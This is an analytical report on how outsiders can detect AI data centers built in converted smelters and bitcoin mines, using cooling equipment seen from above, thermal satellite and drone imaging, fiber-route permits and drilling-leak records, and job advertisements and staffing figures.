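Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling equipment that seems excessive for a building's size as a possible sign of an AI data center. A 10-megawatt AI data center fits into about 2,000 square meters but may need an array of cooling towers, which would be unusual on such a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. This sign is much less useful at a former mill, which may be much larger and still have cooling towers from its industrial use.

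They also report a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The hit rate does not measure how often a classifier would mistake a working factory for a data center, which is the more likely error in an industrial district. Missing the smaller sites matters because 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need only about 6 megawatts, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think a government could probably hide a cluster of that size. An idle factory with its own substation would be a sensible place to put one.

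At a bitcoin mine, backup generators are probably a better sign than cooling equipment. Mines that keep their machines in tanks of fluid already need dry coolers outside, so a row of dry coolers may only mean more mining. Few miners pay for backup power, so a long row of new generators suggests a tenant who cannot tolerate outages, though not necessarily one who runs AI. A site without generators may still run AI, since IREN first put AI chips into its Canadian halls without them.

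### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the group focuses on cooling because it is such a useful clue to power use (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). Equipment that can remove 100 megawatts of heat can support computers drawing roughly 100 megawatts at most.

The estimate starts with the type of cooling equipment. The analyst then counts the units and measures what is visible of each one: the number of fans, their diameter and the area the unit covers. Epoch AI compared these features with the rated capacity of hundreds of commercial products and fitted a separate statistical model for each main type. For air-cooled chillers, for example, the number of fans predicts the capacity of the unit. The remaining steps are simple:

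IT load = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT load × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies, lighting and other non-IT equipment. It must lie between 1 and the peak PUE, because the cooling system removes more heat than the computers produce but less than the facility's total power use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

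Suppose an old mill has acquired 20 dry coolers, and their size and fans suggest that each can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, or 30 megawatts in total. Dividing by an assumed overhead of 1.1 gives an IT load of about 27 megawatts. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility would need about 38 megawatts from the grid. Someone who knew the capacity of the old grid connection could then judge whether the owner had room for more.

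Epoch AI's best published check of its cooling model uses a Google building in Omaha. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts a tower. The water flow in the site's permit implied about 212 megawatts, a difference of less than one percent. This is strong evidence that an analyst can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from above, but it does not confirm the IT load. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would give the building 175 to 210 megawatts of computers, while Epoch AI's entry for the site lists 79 megawatts for each building.

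Part of the difference may arise because the permit figure is based on cooling-tower tons, which include an allowance for heat from the chillers' compressors. Without that allowance, the towers could remove about 169 megawatts of heat from the building, still more than twice the listed IT load. Google may also have installed spare towers or left room for hotter machines. An estimate based on the number of towers alone would greatly overstate the computing at Omaha.

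### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its IT load estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts. Manufacturers' specifications allow for larger errors, since the same unit can have twice or half the predicted capacity depending on how the operator runs it.

In practice the errors have been smaller. In two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, they were 77 to 118 percent of a reference value, such as one calculated from a known number of chips. But the group used those reference values to adjust the model, which accounts for some of the agreement. A fairer test would use sites that were not part of the adjustment.

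Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a far larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove much more heat for the same fan area. Its model returned 1.5 gigawatts, a figure so unrealistic for a building of that size that it revealed the mistake. At an old factory, where the hall may be far larger than the computers need, an inflated figure might look reasonable. An analyst could also count old cooling towers that the new owner no longer uses.

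The method does not work at all on some buildings. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model and expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power. The air-cooled halls at old bitcoin mines pose a similar problem, because their fans may be in the walls and were there before the AI chips.

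Epoch AI therefore compares the cooling estimate with other evidence where it can. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, it had six estimates of each building's total power, drawn from sources including company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Few conversions have this much documentation.

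As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The figure was 15 percent in November 2025, as 404 Media reported. Both figures are shares of computing capacity, not of sites. The database concentrates on large facilities, mostly in the United States, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts are probably missing. A first conversion of 25 megawatts could easily be among them.

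### New halls beside a bitcoin mine

The work is easier to follow when the owner builds new halls, as at the Lake Mariner site in Barker, New York. TeraWulf, which bought the Hawesville smelter, has a bitcoin mine at Lake Mariner on the grounds of a former coal plant. By the end of September 2025, the site had 245 megawatts of bitcoin mining and 22.5 megawatts of other high-performance computing in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*. TeraWulf calls the five main AI buildings CB-1 to CB-5. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, an entry updated in August 2026, covers the last three.

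| Date | What the images or video showed |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2024 | Land clearing for CB-1 |
| June 11, 2025 | Land clearing for CB-3 |
| March 2, 2026 | CB-1 to CB-3 complete with cooling; 17 cooling units on the roof of the unfinished CB-4; the foundation outline of CB-5 |
| May 8, 2026 | Several cooling units running at CB-3 |
| July 23, 2026 | CB-4 mostly complete, with backup generators going in along its east side; CB-5 with some rooftop coolers but no generators |

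The coolers went onto CB-4 before the building had a complete shell. Epoch AI expected that hall to start work by the end of October, so the March image gave nearly eight months' warning. At both CB-4 and CB-5, the rooftop coolers arrived before the generators. Anyone looking only for generators in March would have missed a building that Epoch AI expects to hold 168 megawatts of IT load.

A satellite image shows the coolers but not whether CB-3 was working. To judge that, Epoch AI used a drone video, which showed several of the coolers running on May 8, and TeraWulf's statement that it expected to connect power by the middle of the month. The date a cooler first appears in an image is also only the latest date it could have arrived. A cooler first seen on March 2 may have been there for weeks, depending on when a satellite last took a sharp picture.

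The images did not show who the tenants were either. Company announcements and press reports linked CB-1 and CB-2 to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, and the later halls to Fluidstack, with Anthropic as the likely user. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* gives the first two buildings a combined IT load of 58 megawatts and cites satellite imagery as evidence that they are still operating.

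Epoch AI's two main entries for the site, published 40 days apart, show that an image gives only a rough idea of how much computing a site holds. Both give CB-4 an IT load of 168 megawatts, but the July entry expected that to support the equivalent of about 396,000 H100 chips, and the August entry about 234,000. Epoch AI bases such figures on what it knows about the chips' likely owner and type, and the roof had not changed in any way that would explain the revision.

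TeraWulf might also put AI servers into its older mining halls. Those halls already have power and ventilation, so a light conversion could leave the roof unchanged. Lake Mariner is therefore good evidence that satellites can detect new AI halls at a bitcoin mine, but a weak test of whether they can detect the conversion of existing halls.

### Heat from orbit

Thermal cameras can provide some evidence that the equipment is running, which ordinary images lack. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. At the time, few satellites available to the public were sharp enough to pick out individual parts of a site.

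The British company SatVu now sells images from HotSat-2, a satellite that measures mid-wave infrared radiation day and night. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record gives the satellite's launch date as March 30, 2026. HotSat-2 began commercial service on June 29, according to SatNews (2026), and can record thermal video for up to a minute. SatVu planned to launch HotSat-3 later that year and to have ten or more satellites within two to three years.

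HotSat-2's pixels are 3.5 meters wide. A 100-by-200-meter hall would cover about 1,600 of them, enough to tell a warm end from a cold one. A dry cooler the size of a shipping container would be three or four pixels long and less than one pixel wide, so the satellite can show that a bank of coolers is warm, but not which fans are turning. A large power transformer may cover several pixels, so an analyst could check whether parts of an old substation are carrying power again.

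Free thermal images are much coarser. In *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector*, Friedland and Holloway (2025) tried data from the American satellite Landsat 8 on a data center in Atlanta. Landsat 8's thermal sensor has pixels about 100 meters wide, each covering as much ground as roughly 800 HotSat-2 pixels. A big hall would fill two pixels, which would also include the parking lot and neighboring buildings. They planned to compare several data centers over time, a sensible use for such images because a lasting change at one site is more informative than a single warm patch.

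SatVu's best-known image of computing shows the bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, where Riot is now converting space for AMD. SatVu (2025) released the image in December 2025 and said it showed near-real-time activity. The company told Lagonsin that heat patterns on the chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which sections are working and which are dormant (*SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, 2026).

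However, the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, took the picture before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* suggests the picture was taken in 2023. It is therefore a useful record of Rockdale as a bitcoin mine to compare with a later image, but it shows nothing about the conversion.

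A single satellite can't watch a site continuously, and clouds block infrared as well as visible light. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu nonetheless promises investors round-the-clock monitoring in any weather, with independent proof of when a data center starts work. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the first images from HotSat-2, which were of energy sites. One showed activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This supports the idea that thermal images can reveal activity before it is announced, although a refinery has much hotter equipment than a data center.

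No independent test of SatVu's images on a data center appears to be public, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imagery as a subject for future research. The closest evidence comes from SynMax, a data firm that, like SatVu, has a commercial interest in thermal imaging. It offers thermal drone visits for $1,000 each. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* reports that the company's drones found two 52-megawatt units running and two more complete but idle at a campus in Red Oak, Texas. An industry database still listed one of the running units as under construction.

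SynMax also flew its drone over DataOne's campus in Vineland, New Jersey, where gas generators later ran without permits. On March 9, 2026, one 50-megawatt building had all its rooftop cooling in place and a reported start date of October 2025, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* classed it as not operational. Someone relying on ordinary images could have counted the building as working for months before it was. These results show that heat is a useful sign of operation, but drones fly much closer than satellites, so HotSat-2 might not have detected it as well.

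### Why mining and AI look alike

A bitcoin machine and an AI server that each draw one kilowatt give off the same amount of heat. If the owner of a 25-megawatt mining hall fills it with 25 megawatts of AI computers and keeps the old fans, the total heat hardly changes. The warm patches in a thermal image might move a little with the racks, but they could also move if a miner rearranged its machines.

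Thermal images are also a poor way to measure a data center's total heat output, because air or water vapor carries most of the heat away, while the camera detects radiation from surfaces. A roof at about 27°C gives off roughly 60 watts more per square meter if it warms by 10°C. The whole roof of the 100-by-200-meter hall would then give off about 1.2 megawatts more, a small fraction of what the computers inside might use. The sun can warm a dark roof by more than 10°C, so night images are usually easier to interpret.

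An analyst may learn more from where heat leaves a site than from how much leaves. If heat once came from vents all along a cryptocurrency mining shed and now comes from a new bank of dry coolers, the owner has probably installed liquid cooling. This is consistent with AI computing, but also with mining machines cooled in tanks of liquid. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others, though they think infrared could help show whether a site is in use.

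Repeated thermal images might help distinguish AI halls from mining halls where miners switch off for the grid. A hall that stays warm every time power is scarce is more likely to have an AI tenant than one that goes cold. According to the WMO record, HotSat-2 crosses the equator at local noon, so it normally passes over a site around noon and midnight. But in Texas, summer power tends to be scarcest in the late afternoon and early evening, between those passes. Satellites that pass over at those hours, or a drone flown on an evening when power is scarce, would provide a better test.

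Satellites can also detect exhaust gas if a site burns enough fuel. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used NASA's TEMPO instrument to measure pollution from the gas plant that supplies xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. TEMPO covers the mainland United States every hour in daylight, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. Colossus 2 had a computing load of nearly one gigawatt in July 2026, and its power plant is about 1.5 kilometers away. The method could reveal that a very large site has started generating its own power, whether or not its permits allow it, but a smaller conversion that runs on an old grid connection produces no comparable plume.

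### The dispute over satellite imagery

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from an image. The Federation agrees that no ordinary image can show what is inside a data hall, but argues that people can still use images to check what companies say about construction and to make broad estimates of capacity.

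Its main example is a data center that Khazna, an Emirati company, is building in Ajman. Khazna announced 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and said on October 15, 2024 that construction had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed a marked-out perimeter and disturbed ground, so the claim was accurate. On April 21, 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed that Khazna had not finished the foundations, and steelwork was still going up in August.

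Khazna first promised to start operations by the third quarter of 2025. Its April statement moved completion of an initial phase to December 2026, which fitted the images much better. The Federation acknowledges that the company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the later images make it hard to find a meaning that would make the claim true. An investor or an official could have discovered the delay from the images, without visiting the site or asking the company.

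The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Federation considers ordinary imagery poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or monitoring finished ones, and its capacity estimates rely on Epoch AI's work, to which the guide's author contributed. Epoch AI's record partly resolves Heim and Pilz's doubt about power, since a figure within a factor of 1.4 is good enough for many purposes. Their doubt about chips has held up better, given the large revision at Lake Mariner.

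For conversions, those who doubt that the work can be tracked from above have the stronger case. Khazna's Ajman site was nearly empty ground in May 2024, with two fenced construction yards and some storage units, so each stage of the work was visible. If Khazna had put the same 20 halls into an existing factory, the April image would have shown a finished roof, and an outsider could not have told from above whether the work inside had started.

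## Does the new fiber connection leave a trace?

A converted site needs an outside data connection. If no suitable cable runs nearby, a crew has to dig or drill a route across other people's land, and many of those owners and their regulators require paperwork. A new route can therefore be one of the earliest traces of a conversion. But developers can easily avoid leaving this trace, because one modern cable can carry more data than almost any AI site needs, and they can often rent part of a cable already in the ground.

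### How much bandwidth a site needs

A smelter's outside connection carries phone calls, office traffic and some readings from its control systems. A bitcoin mine also needs little bandwidth. Each machine receives a short description of the current puzzle, makes trillions of guesses a second on its own, and sends back only the rare useful result. If each machine uses 3.5 kilowatts and exchanges one kilobit of data a second, a 25-megawatt mine would have about 7,000 machines and need about 7 megabits a second, which a home broadband line could carry.

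AI computers exchange far more data, but mostly with each other. In Microsoft's newest AI data centers, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with others in its rack and 800 gigabits a second with chips in other racks, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture*. A 25-megawatt hall with 185 racks of 72 chips would have about 13,300 chips, and their links to other racks would total more than 10 million gigabits a second. All this cabling is indoors, where outsiders don't see it.

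The connection to the outside is far smaller than the network inside. The South Korean phone company KT now sells circuits of 400 or 800 gigabits a second to AI data centers, up from a maximum of about 100, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. Its fastest circuit has the same capacity as one chip's link across the hall. KT also offers separate routes to the same site, so that one cut cable does not take the site offline. For an outsider looking for traces, the second route may matter more than speed, because an old factory may already have one good cable, but a tenant who insists on two could still make the owner dig.

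Spreading a training run over several sites takes much more capacity. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and the sites regularly combine what they have learned. For a simple exchange between two sites:

bandwidth = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ seconds allowed

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. An update for one trillion parameters at 16 bits each is 16 terabits. Sending it in 10 seconds takes 1.6 terabits a second in each direction, the capacity of two of KT's fastest circuits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed, and at that speed sending the update would take about three days.

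Developers already train models across multiple data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centers are not public. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a much larger project, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The design calls for 6 petabits a second of bandwidth, according to AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training*.

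Even 6 petabits a second would fit in one ordinary cable. A pair of glass strands, one for each direction, can carry roughly 30 to 70 terabits a second, so the connection would need between 86 and 200 pairs, or at most 400 strands. Cables with 864 strands are common, so the trench for a very large AI network can look the same as one for a town's broadband.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 new fiber miles in a year, but these may not have required much digging. If the company counts each strand separately, as the US tariff does, a 700-mile cable with about 170 strands would provide about that many. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says some of the fiber in its AI network was older cable the company had acquired years earlier.

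### From survey to splice

Before anyone digs, surveyors check the route for wetlands, buried pipes and historic remains. A private company can usually keep this work confidential, but public funding comes with reporting requirements. Zayo, a large American fiber company, had to describe a new Texas route, including its environmental clearance, historical survey and permission to use highway land, in progress reports on a federal grant (Zayo, 2026).

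The builder then needs the right to run cable across or along other people's property. Highway agencies issue permits for cables beside roads, and private owners sign easements, which counties usually record with the deeds. Records of railway crossings can be very precise. In July 2025 a consultant asked Pennsylvania's utility regulator to approve a fiber line across a railroad in Scranton. The filing, Eagle 1 Resources' *Proposed installation of a Fiber Optics wire line* (2025), lists the applicant, Loop Telecom Pennsylvania, along with the street, the railroad milepost and the coordinates.

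When a fiber route crosses a river or wetland, environmental regulators get involved. Maryland uses a joint application for state and federal approval, and the state can sometimes grant both. A letter from the Maryland Department of the Environment (2021) acknowledging an application for an unrelated project lists the project's name and address, the date the application arrived and a tracking number. Permits may also give the size and depth of the hole for the cable. For a rural project in Somerset County, the Maryland Board of Public Works file specifies a 3-inch hole at least 10 feet below the creek beds, for a 2-inch conduit with two cables.

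In open country, an excavator cuts a trench, and workers lay plastic ducts in it and cover them. To get under a river or a busy road, a crew uses horizontal directional drilling, in which a steerable drill bores down, across and up again. Workers later pull or blow cable through the ducts, and technicians splice the fiber strands by fusing their ends together. Splicing usually comes last, so a finished trench doesn't mean that the connection works. When the City of Alexandria, Virginia, described its municipal network as substantially complete, workers still had to splice fiber and install termination panels.

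| Step | Public record | Visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Rare without public funding | No |
| Rights of way | Road permits, railway filings, easements | No |
| River and wetland permits | Usually, often with maps | No |
| Trenching | Often a stormwater permit | A strip of bare soil, for weeks or until plants regrow |
| Drilling | Inspection reports, especially after leaks | Rigs, pits and pipe, for days to months |
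| Pulling cable and splicing | Almost none | A truck beside a manhole, for hours or days |

A fresh fiber trench through a green field could show up even in free satellite images, because the diggers and piles of soil disturb a strip much wider than the trench itself. The trench would be easy to miss in a plowed field or along a road. An image taken about a year later may show no trace of it.

### The fiber ring at Quantum Frederick

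The former Eastalco aluminum smelter in Frederick County, Maryland, is an unusually well-documented example. The developer Quantum Loophole and the investment firm TPG acquired the site from Alcoa in 2021, according to AlCircle's *Former Alcoa site in Maryland to be transformed into Rowan’s data center*, and it became a 2,100-acre data center campus called Quantum Frederick. The partners had land and expected plenty of power, but the region's main cluster of data centers and networks is across the Potomac River, around Ashburn, Virginia. Quantum Loophole therefore decided to build a fiber ring of about 40 miles, called QLoop, with one path to Virginia on each side.

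Telecom Ramblings' *Quantum Loophole Starts Digging for QLoop* (2022) reported the start of work on July 21, 2022, and noted that the company had not specified where it would cross the Potomac. Maryland had granted the waterway permit on June 16, according to Frederick County's *QLoop Communications Services, LLC Activity in the FEMA Floodplain* (2023), which gives the permit's tracking number as 202161612. The unrelated application in the 2021 acknowledgement letter arrived on July 30 of that year and has the number 202161394. If the state numbers applications in order, QLoop's arrived between August and December 2021, at least half a year before the announcement.

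The county file is also the best public description of the route. It describes a 42-mile ring from "a datacenter campus in Frederick County" through Montgomery County and into Loudoun County, Virginia, costing $100 million, or about $2.4 million a mile. The sections in question follow an existing Potomac Edison power-line corridor, and everything permanent is underground. Other old smelters have similar corridors. A developer who can use one needs to negotiate with fewer owners and clear less land, which leaves less for a satellite to detect.

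Drilling under the Potomac took most of a year. Quantum Loophole said the first crossing was 3,900 feet long and was drilled from August to December 2022, and the second was 3,000 feet long and was finished on May 3, 2023. Parts of the work were easy to see while it was under way. Photographs published by Data Center Post show 30 ducts banded together, and pipes two feet across lying on the Maryland bank before crews pulled them under the river. Capacity reported in *Snowhorn’s QLoop digs into the mud and under the river* that the company's chief executive, Josh Snowhorn, had posted pictures of the digging.

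The size of the QLoop project suggested data centers long before there were any on the site. Its design has 34 two-inch ducts, each able to hold a cable of 6,912 strands, for a total of about 235,000. A builder who installs dozens of ducts probably expects several large customers. The rural crossing in Somerset County had one such duct. A single duct could connect either a village or an AI site, because it could hold many times the 400 strands that Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network might need.

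### What the drilling leaks revealed

Drillers pump in a mud of water and bentonite clay to cool the drill and carry away the cuttings. If the pressure cracks the ground, mud can escape to the surface or into a stream. The industry calls this a frac-out. QLoop had many frac-outs, which left a much fuller public record than the permits did.

In an August 2023 letter to a state senator about the site, the Maryland Department of the Environment said it planned a penalty for the fiber drilling, separate from a case over water pumped into Tuscarora Creek (*Quantum Loophole Development Site*). The letter mentions the smelter, the data center plan and the fiber line together, which few routine permits do. Inspectors visited the fiber project 25 times between August 2022 and October 2023, according to Inside Towers' *Maryland Environment Dept. Rescinds Quantum Loophole Settlement*. In June 2024 the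 department withdrew a $130,000 settlement offer and passed the matter to the state's attorney general. It is unclear how the case ended.

More leaks followed in April 2024, when a contractor was drilling under the Monocacy River. On April 4 an inspector from the Maryland Department of the Environment (2024) found three, including one that was releasing muddy water into a stream. The county then stopped the work. Frederick County's *Work Stoppage Ordered Following Environmental Incident* (2024) is dated April 4 and puts the order on "Monday afternoon", which would mean April 1. But the state inspector found the drill running on April 4 and reported on April 10 that the county had halted it, so Monday, April 8 is more likely. Drilling had resumed by April 25, and a later report from the Maryland Department of the Environment (2024) lists six leaks, two of which the company had not reported.

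These inspections are better evidence of progress than the company's schedule. In May 2023 Quantum Loophole expected to finish the ring in the second quarter of 2024 and called the remaining work "smooth sailing". On April 10, 2024, the drill was still about 90 feet short of its planned exit hole, and the state listed violations elsewhere on the route. WUSA9, a Washington television station that published the reports, counted violations at 19 or more locations.

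A search of the state's files for "Eastalco" or "Quantum Frederick" could easily have missed the inspection reports, because the inspector filed the project as "QLoop LLC - Sage Fiber", with an address in Poolesville, in neighboring Montgomery County. The reports give coordinates, permit numbers and the contractors' names. They describe the authorized work as a 41-mile ring, with 25 miles in Maryland, and estimate that it would temporarily disturb about five acres of floodplain. The state would have far less on file about the project if the driller had been more careful.

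Quantum Loophole later lost control of both the campus and the ring. Catellus' *Statement on the Quantum Frederick Project* names TPG as manager and Catellus as the sole developer. Public reports don't make clear whether or when the ring was finished, but work on the campus went ahead. A photograph from October 3, 2025, in *What to know about data centers in Maryland* (Overs, 2026) shows a large data center under construction there, more than three years after the state granted the waterway permit. AlCircle puts the first phase, by the developer Rowan, at 300 megawatts in four buildings.

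An outsider could therefore have learned from the fiber records, years in advance, that data centers were coming, though the sale of the smelter came first. The records were much weaker evidence of AI, because Quantum Loophole designed the ring before ChatGPT existed and cloud companies that run ordinary websites need fiber too. The number of ducts also doesn't predict how much computing the campus will hold. The first plan was for only 3,456 strands, and in July 2026 the county temporarily halted new data center development (Gibson (2026), in *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development*), which means many of the ducts could stay empty for years. Still, *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026) describes Frederick's as Maryland's only large-scale data center development, so an outsider could easily have worked out which project the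 ring was for.

### When nobody needs to dig

Some old industrial sites probably have fiber already. Electric utilities use it to control the grid, as Baltimore's utility, BGE (2025), noted when it finished a new underground route. A cable that serves a smelter's substation may have spare strands, but the utility has to be willing and legally able to rent them out. A bitcoin mine's owner may have installed a large cable from the start, since the strands are cheap compared with the trench.

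Where fiber runs close to a site, a developer can lease unused strands, called dark fiber, and attach its own equipment at each end. In Arizona, a contractor markets spare conduit and dark fiber along several interstate highways for the state, and Lightwave's *Building broadband* reports a sale of long-term rights to use strands there. The developer may then need to dig only a short link from the highway to the building. Even the Frederick area had a possible alternative, a 65-mile route that another company had already built from Ashburn into Maryland with its own Potomac crossing (Telecom Ramblings). A smaller campus might have been able to use strands on that route and dig a much shorter trench.

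Many AI sites also need to move little data. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit connection could deliver it in just over 13 hours, or a truck could carry it on disks. Answering questions in text needs little bandwidth too: sending 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 people takes 160 megabits a second. A hall that trains one model or serves a chatbot could therefore work with a connection that many office buildings already have. Images and video need far more, and customers who move their own data in and out may want fast circuits.

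Training across several sites is the best reason to build a large new connection, and distance affects whether the owner lays new fiber or rents existing cable. An older SemiAnalysis article, *Multi-Datacenter Training*, described Google adding high-bandwidth fiber between sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 to 50 miles apart, a distance at which a company can reasonably build its own route. Over hundreds of miles, it will probably use existing cable for much of the way. Researchers are also finding ways for sites to exchange less data. Epoch AI considers low-bandwidth training technically feasible for the largest models, though it doubts that loosely organized groups will gather enough computers for it this decade. A company that already owns several converted mines would not have that problem.

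It is still unclear what trace a new fiber connection to TeraWulf's Hawesville site would leave. TeraWulf's *Our Sites* says Anthropic has leased the campus for 20 years and that capacity should start to become available in 2027. The Hawesville entry advertises immediate power but doesn't mention fiber, while the Lake Mariner entry promises "ultra-low latency", or very short network delays. If Hawesville needs a new cable under the Ohio River, the builder will have to apply to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which often publishes notices of large projects. A cable laid along a road from the Kentucky side might appear only in a highway office's permit log.

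## What do job advertisements and construction crews reveal?

TeraWulf has disclosed far more about the workers it needs at Hawesville than about the site's fiber. Kentucky's utility regulator has to approve the site's electricity contract, and its staff asked for a list of every permanent job. Few owners publish anything as detailed, so an outsider usually has to infer the workforce from job ads, layoff notices and employment filings. These records can help show what kind of site an owner is building, but at the best-documented conversions they appeared after the project was public.

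### Builders and permanent staff

A conversion needs builders first, then permanent staff. Electricians install transformers and switchgear, pipefitters assemble the cooling pipes, and commissioning engineers test each system before the owner takes over. The permanent staff are mostly technicians who look after power and cooling. A smaller number are controls engineers, network technicians and cluster engineers, who keep thousands of chips working together as one computer.

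Ads for builders rarely show that a project is for AI. xAI's *Electrician, Construction (Colossus)* (2026) was for electricians in Memphis who could install substation equipment and switch circuits of up to 161,000 volts. Without the company and project names, the same ad would suit a steel mill. The Hawesville site has five power lines at that voltage, so the smelter's former electricians may well have the right experience. Paper mills also employ pipefitters, and power plants also hire commissioning engineers. Outsiders may also miss the most specialized builders, because employers often hire them before advertising the job, according to LVI Associates (2025), a recruitment firm with a commercial interest in the claim.

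Ads for permanent staff can be more revealing, as two from Rockdale in April 2026 show. Riot Platforms' *Data Center Technician*, which came down on April 27, was for someone to unpack bitcoin machines, install them and connect them with Cat-5, the copper cable found in ordinary offices. Riot Platforms' *Critical Operations Engineer (Rockdale, TX)* (2026), posted on April 14, was for someone who knew uninterruptible power supplies and backup generators and could check cooling hoses and drip trays for leaks, none of which an air-cooled bitcoin mine needs.

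Rockdale also has mining machines in tanks of fluid, though, and Riot was looking for a pump mechanic at about the same time, so asking for experience with pumps and coolant is weak evidence of AI there. Hoses and drip trays suggest liquid-cooled racks more strongly, but Riot mentioned neither AI nor its tenant, AMD, in the ad. In its listing for a *Data Center Critical Operations Engineering Technician*, Riot was even vaguer, asking applicants to be ready to work in "a mining or data center environment", although AMD's lease was already public by then. According to Foley, AMD can expand from 25 to 200 megawatts, so later ads may be most useful for judging how fast the site is growing.

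Network jobs are probably the best sign that a site is meant for AI, because an AI hall needs a lot of fiber between its racks, while a bitcoin mine can run on copper cable. In July 2024 the Daily Memphian reported that xAI planned to hire a "fiber team" of 80 to 120 people, according to *Imported talent, local pollution*, an article from Oligarch Watch's newsletter, which is critical of the company. Ordinary cloud data centers also hire fiber technicians, but a team that large suggests a very dense network.

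An ad for a cluster engineer who knows how to link AI chips would be stronger evidence, but that person may work far from the site. In September 2024, when xAI's Memphis computers were already running, most of the company's 37 openings were in California, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024).

Many advertisements for permanent jobs can be linked to AI only through the employer's description of itself. In *Manager, Data Center Facilities* (2026), xAI sought someone to oversee plumbing, cleaning and landscaping for offices and support buildings. If a maintenance contractor had advertised the same duties under its own name, a reader would have learned almost nothing about the site.

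### How many people a conversion employs

In an energy plan filed with Kentucky's government in August 2026, TeraWulf forecast 800 to 1,000 construction jobs at Hawesville and 95 permanent ones. The permanent staff will include 56 operators, 15 maintenance technicians, four security guards and only seven IT technicians. The rest are mostly supervisors and facilities workers.

The number of IT staff is low because TeraWulf will run the building and Anthropic, its tenant, will run the computers. Based on its experience at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf expects the tenant to need up to the same number of people again. The owner's job ads may therefore look like those of a power plant, while the ads that point to AI carry the name of the tenant or its contractor.

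To compare sites of different sizes:

workers per 100 megawatts = number of workers ÷ site power in megawatts × 100

The Hawesville data center will have 95 permanent jobs for 482 megawatts of grid power, or about 20 per 100 megawatts. If the tenant hires as many people as TeraWulf, that rises to 39. Per 100 megawatts of planned IT load, which totals about 370 megawatts, the figures are 26 and 51. The smelter used the same 482 megawatts of grid power and had 628 employees, or 130 per 100 megawatts, when Century announced the shutdown in 2022, according to Givens in *Century Aluminum will layoff 628, curtail operations up to a year*. The data center will replace between 15 and 30 percent of the lost jobs.

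The figures for Memphis are much less certain. The local utility expected xAI's first data center to need 150 megawatts, and Musk said in September 2024 that it would double in size. The table assumes that its power use doubled too.

| | Hawesville, Kentucky | Memphis, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 482 MW | 300 MW (assumed) |
| Construction workers | 800–1,000 (forecast) | 800–1,100 (claims from mid-2025) |
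| Construction workers per 100 MW | 166–207 | 267–367 |
| Permanent staff | 95, or up to 190 with the tenant's | At least 99 (January 2026) |
| Permanent staff per 100 MW | 20–39 | At least 33 |
| Closed plant's workforce | 628 | 530 |

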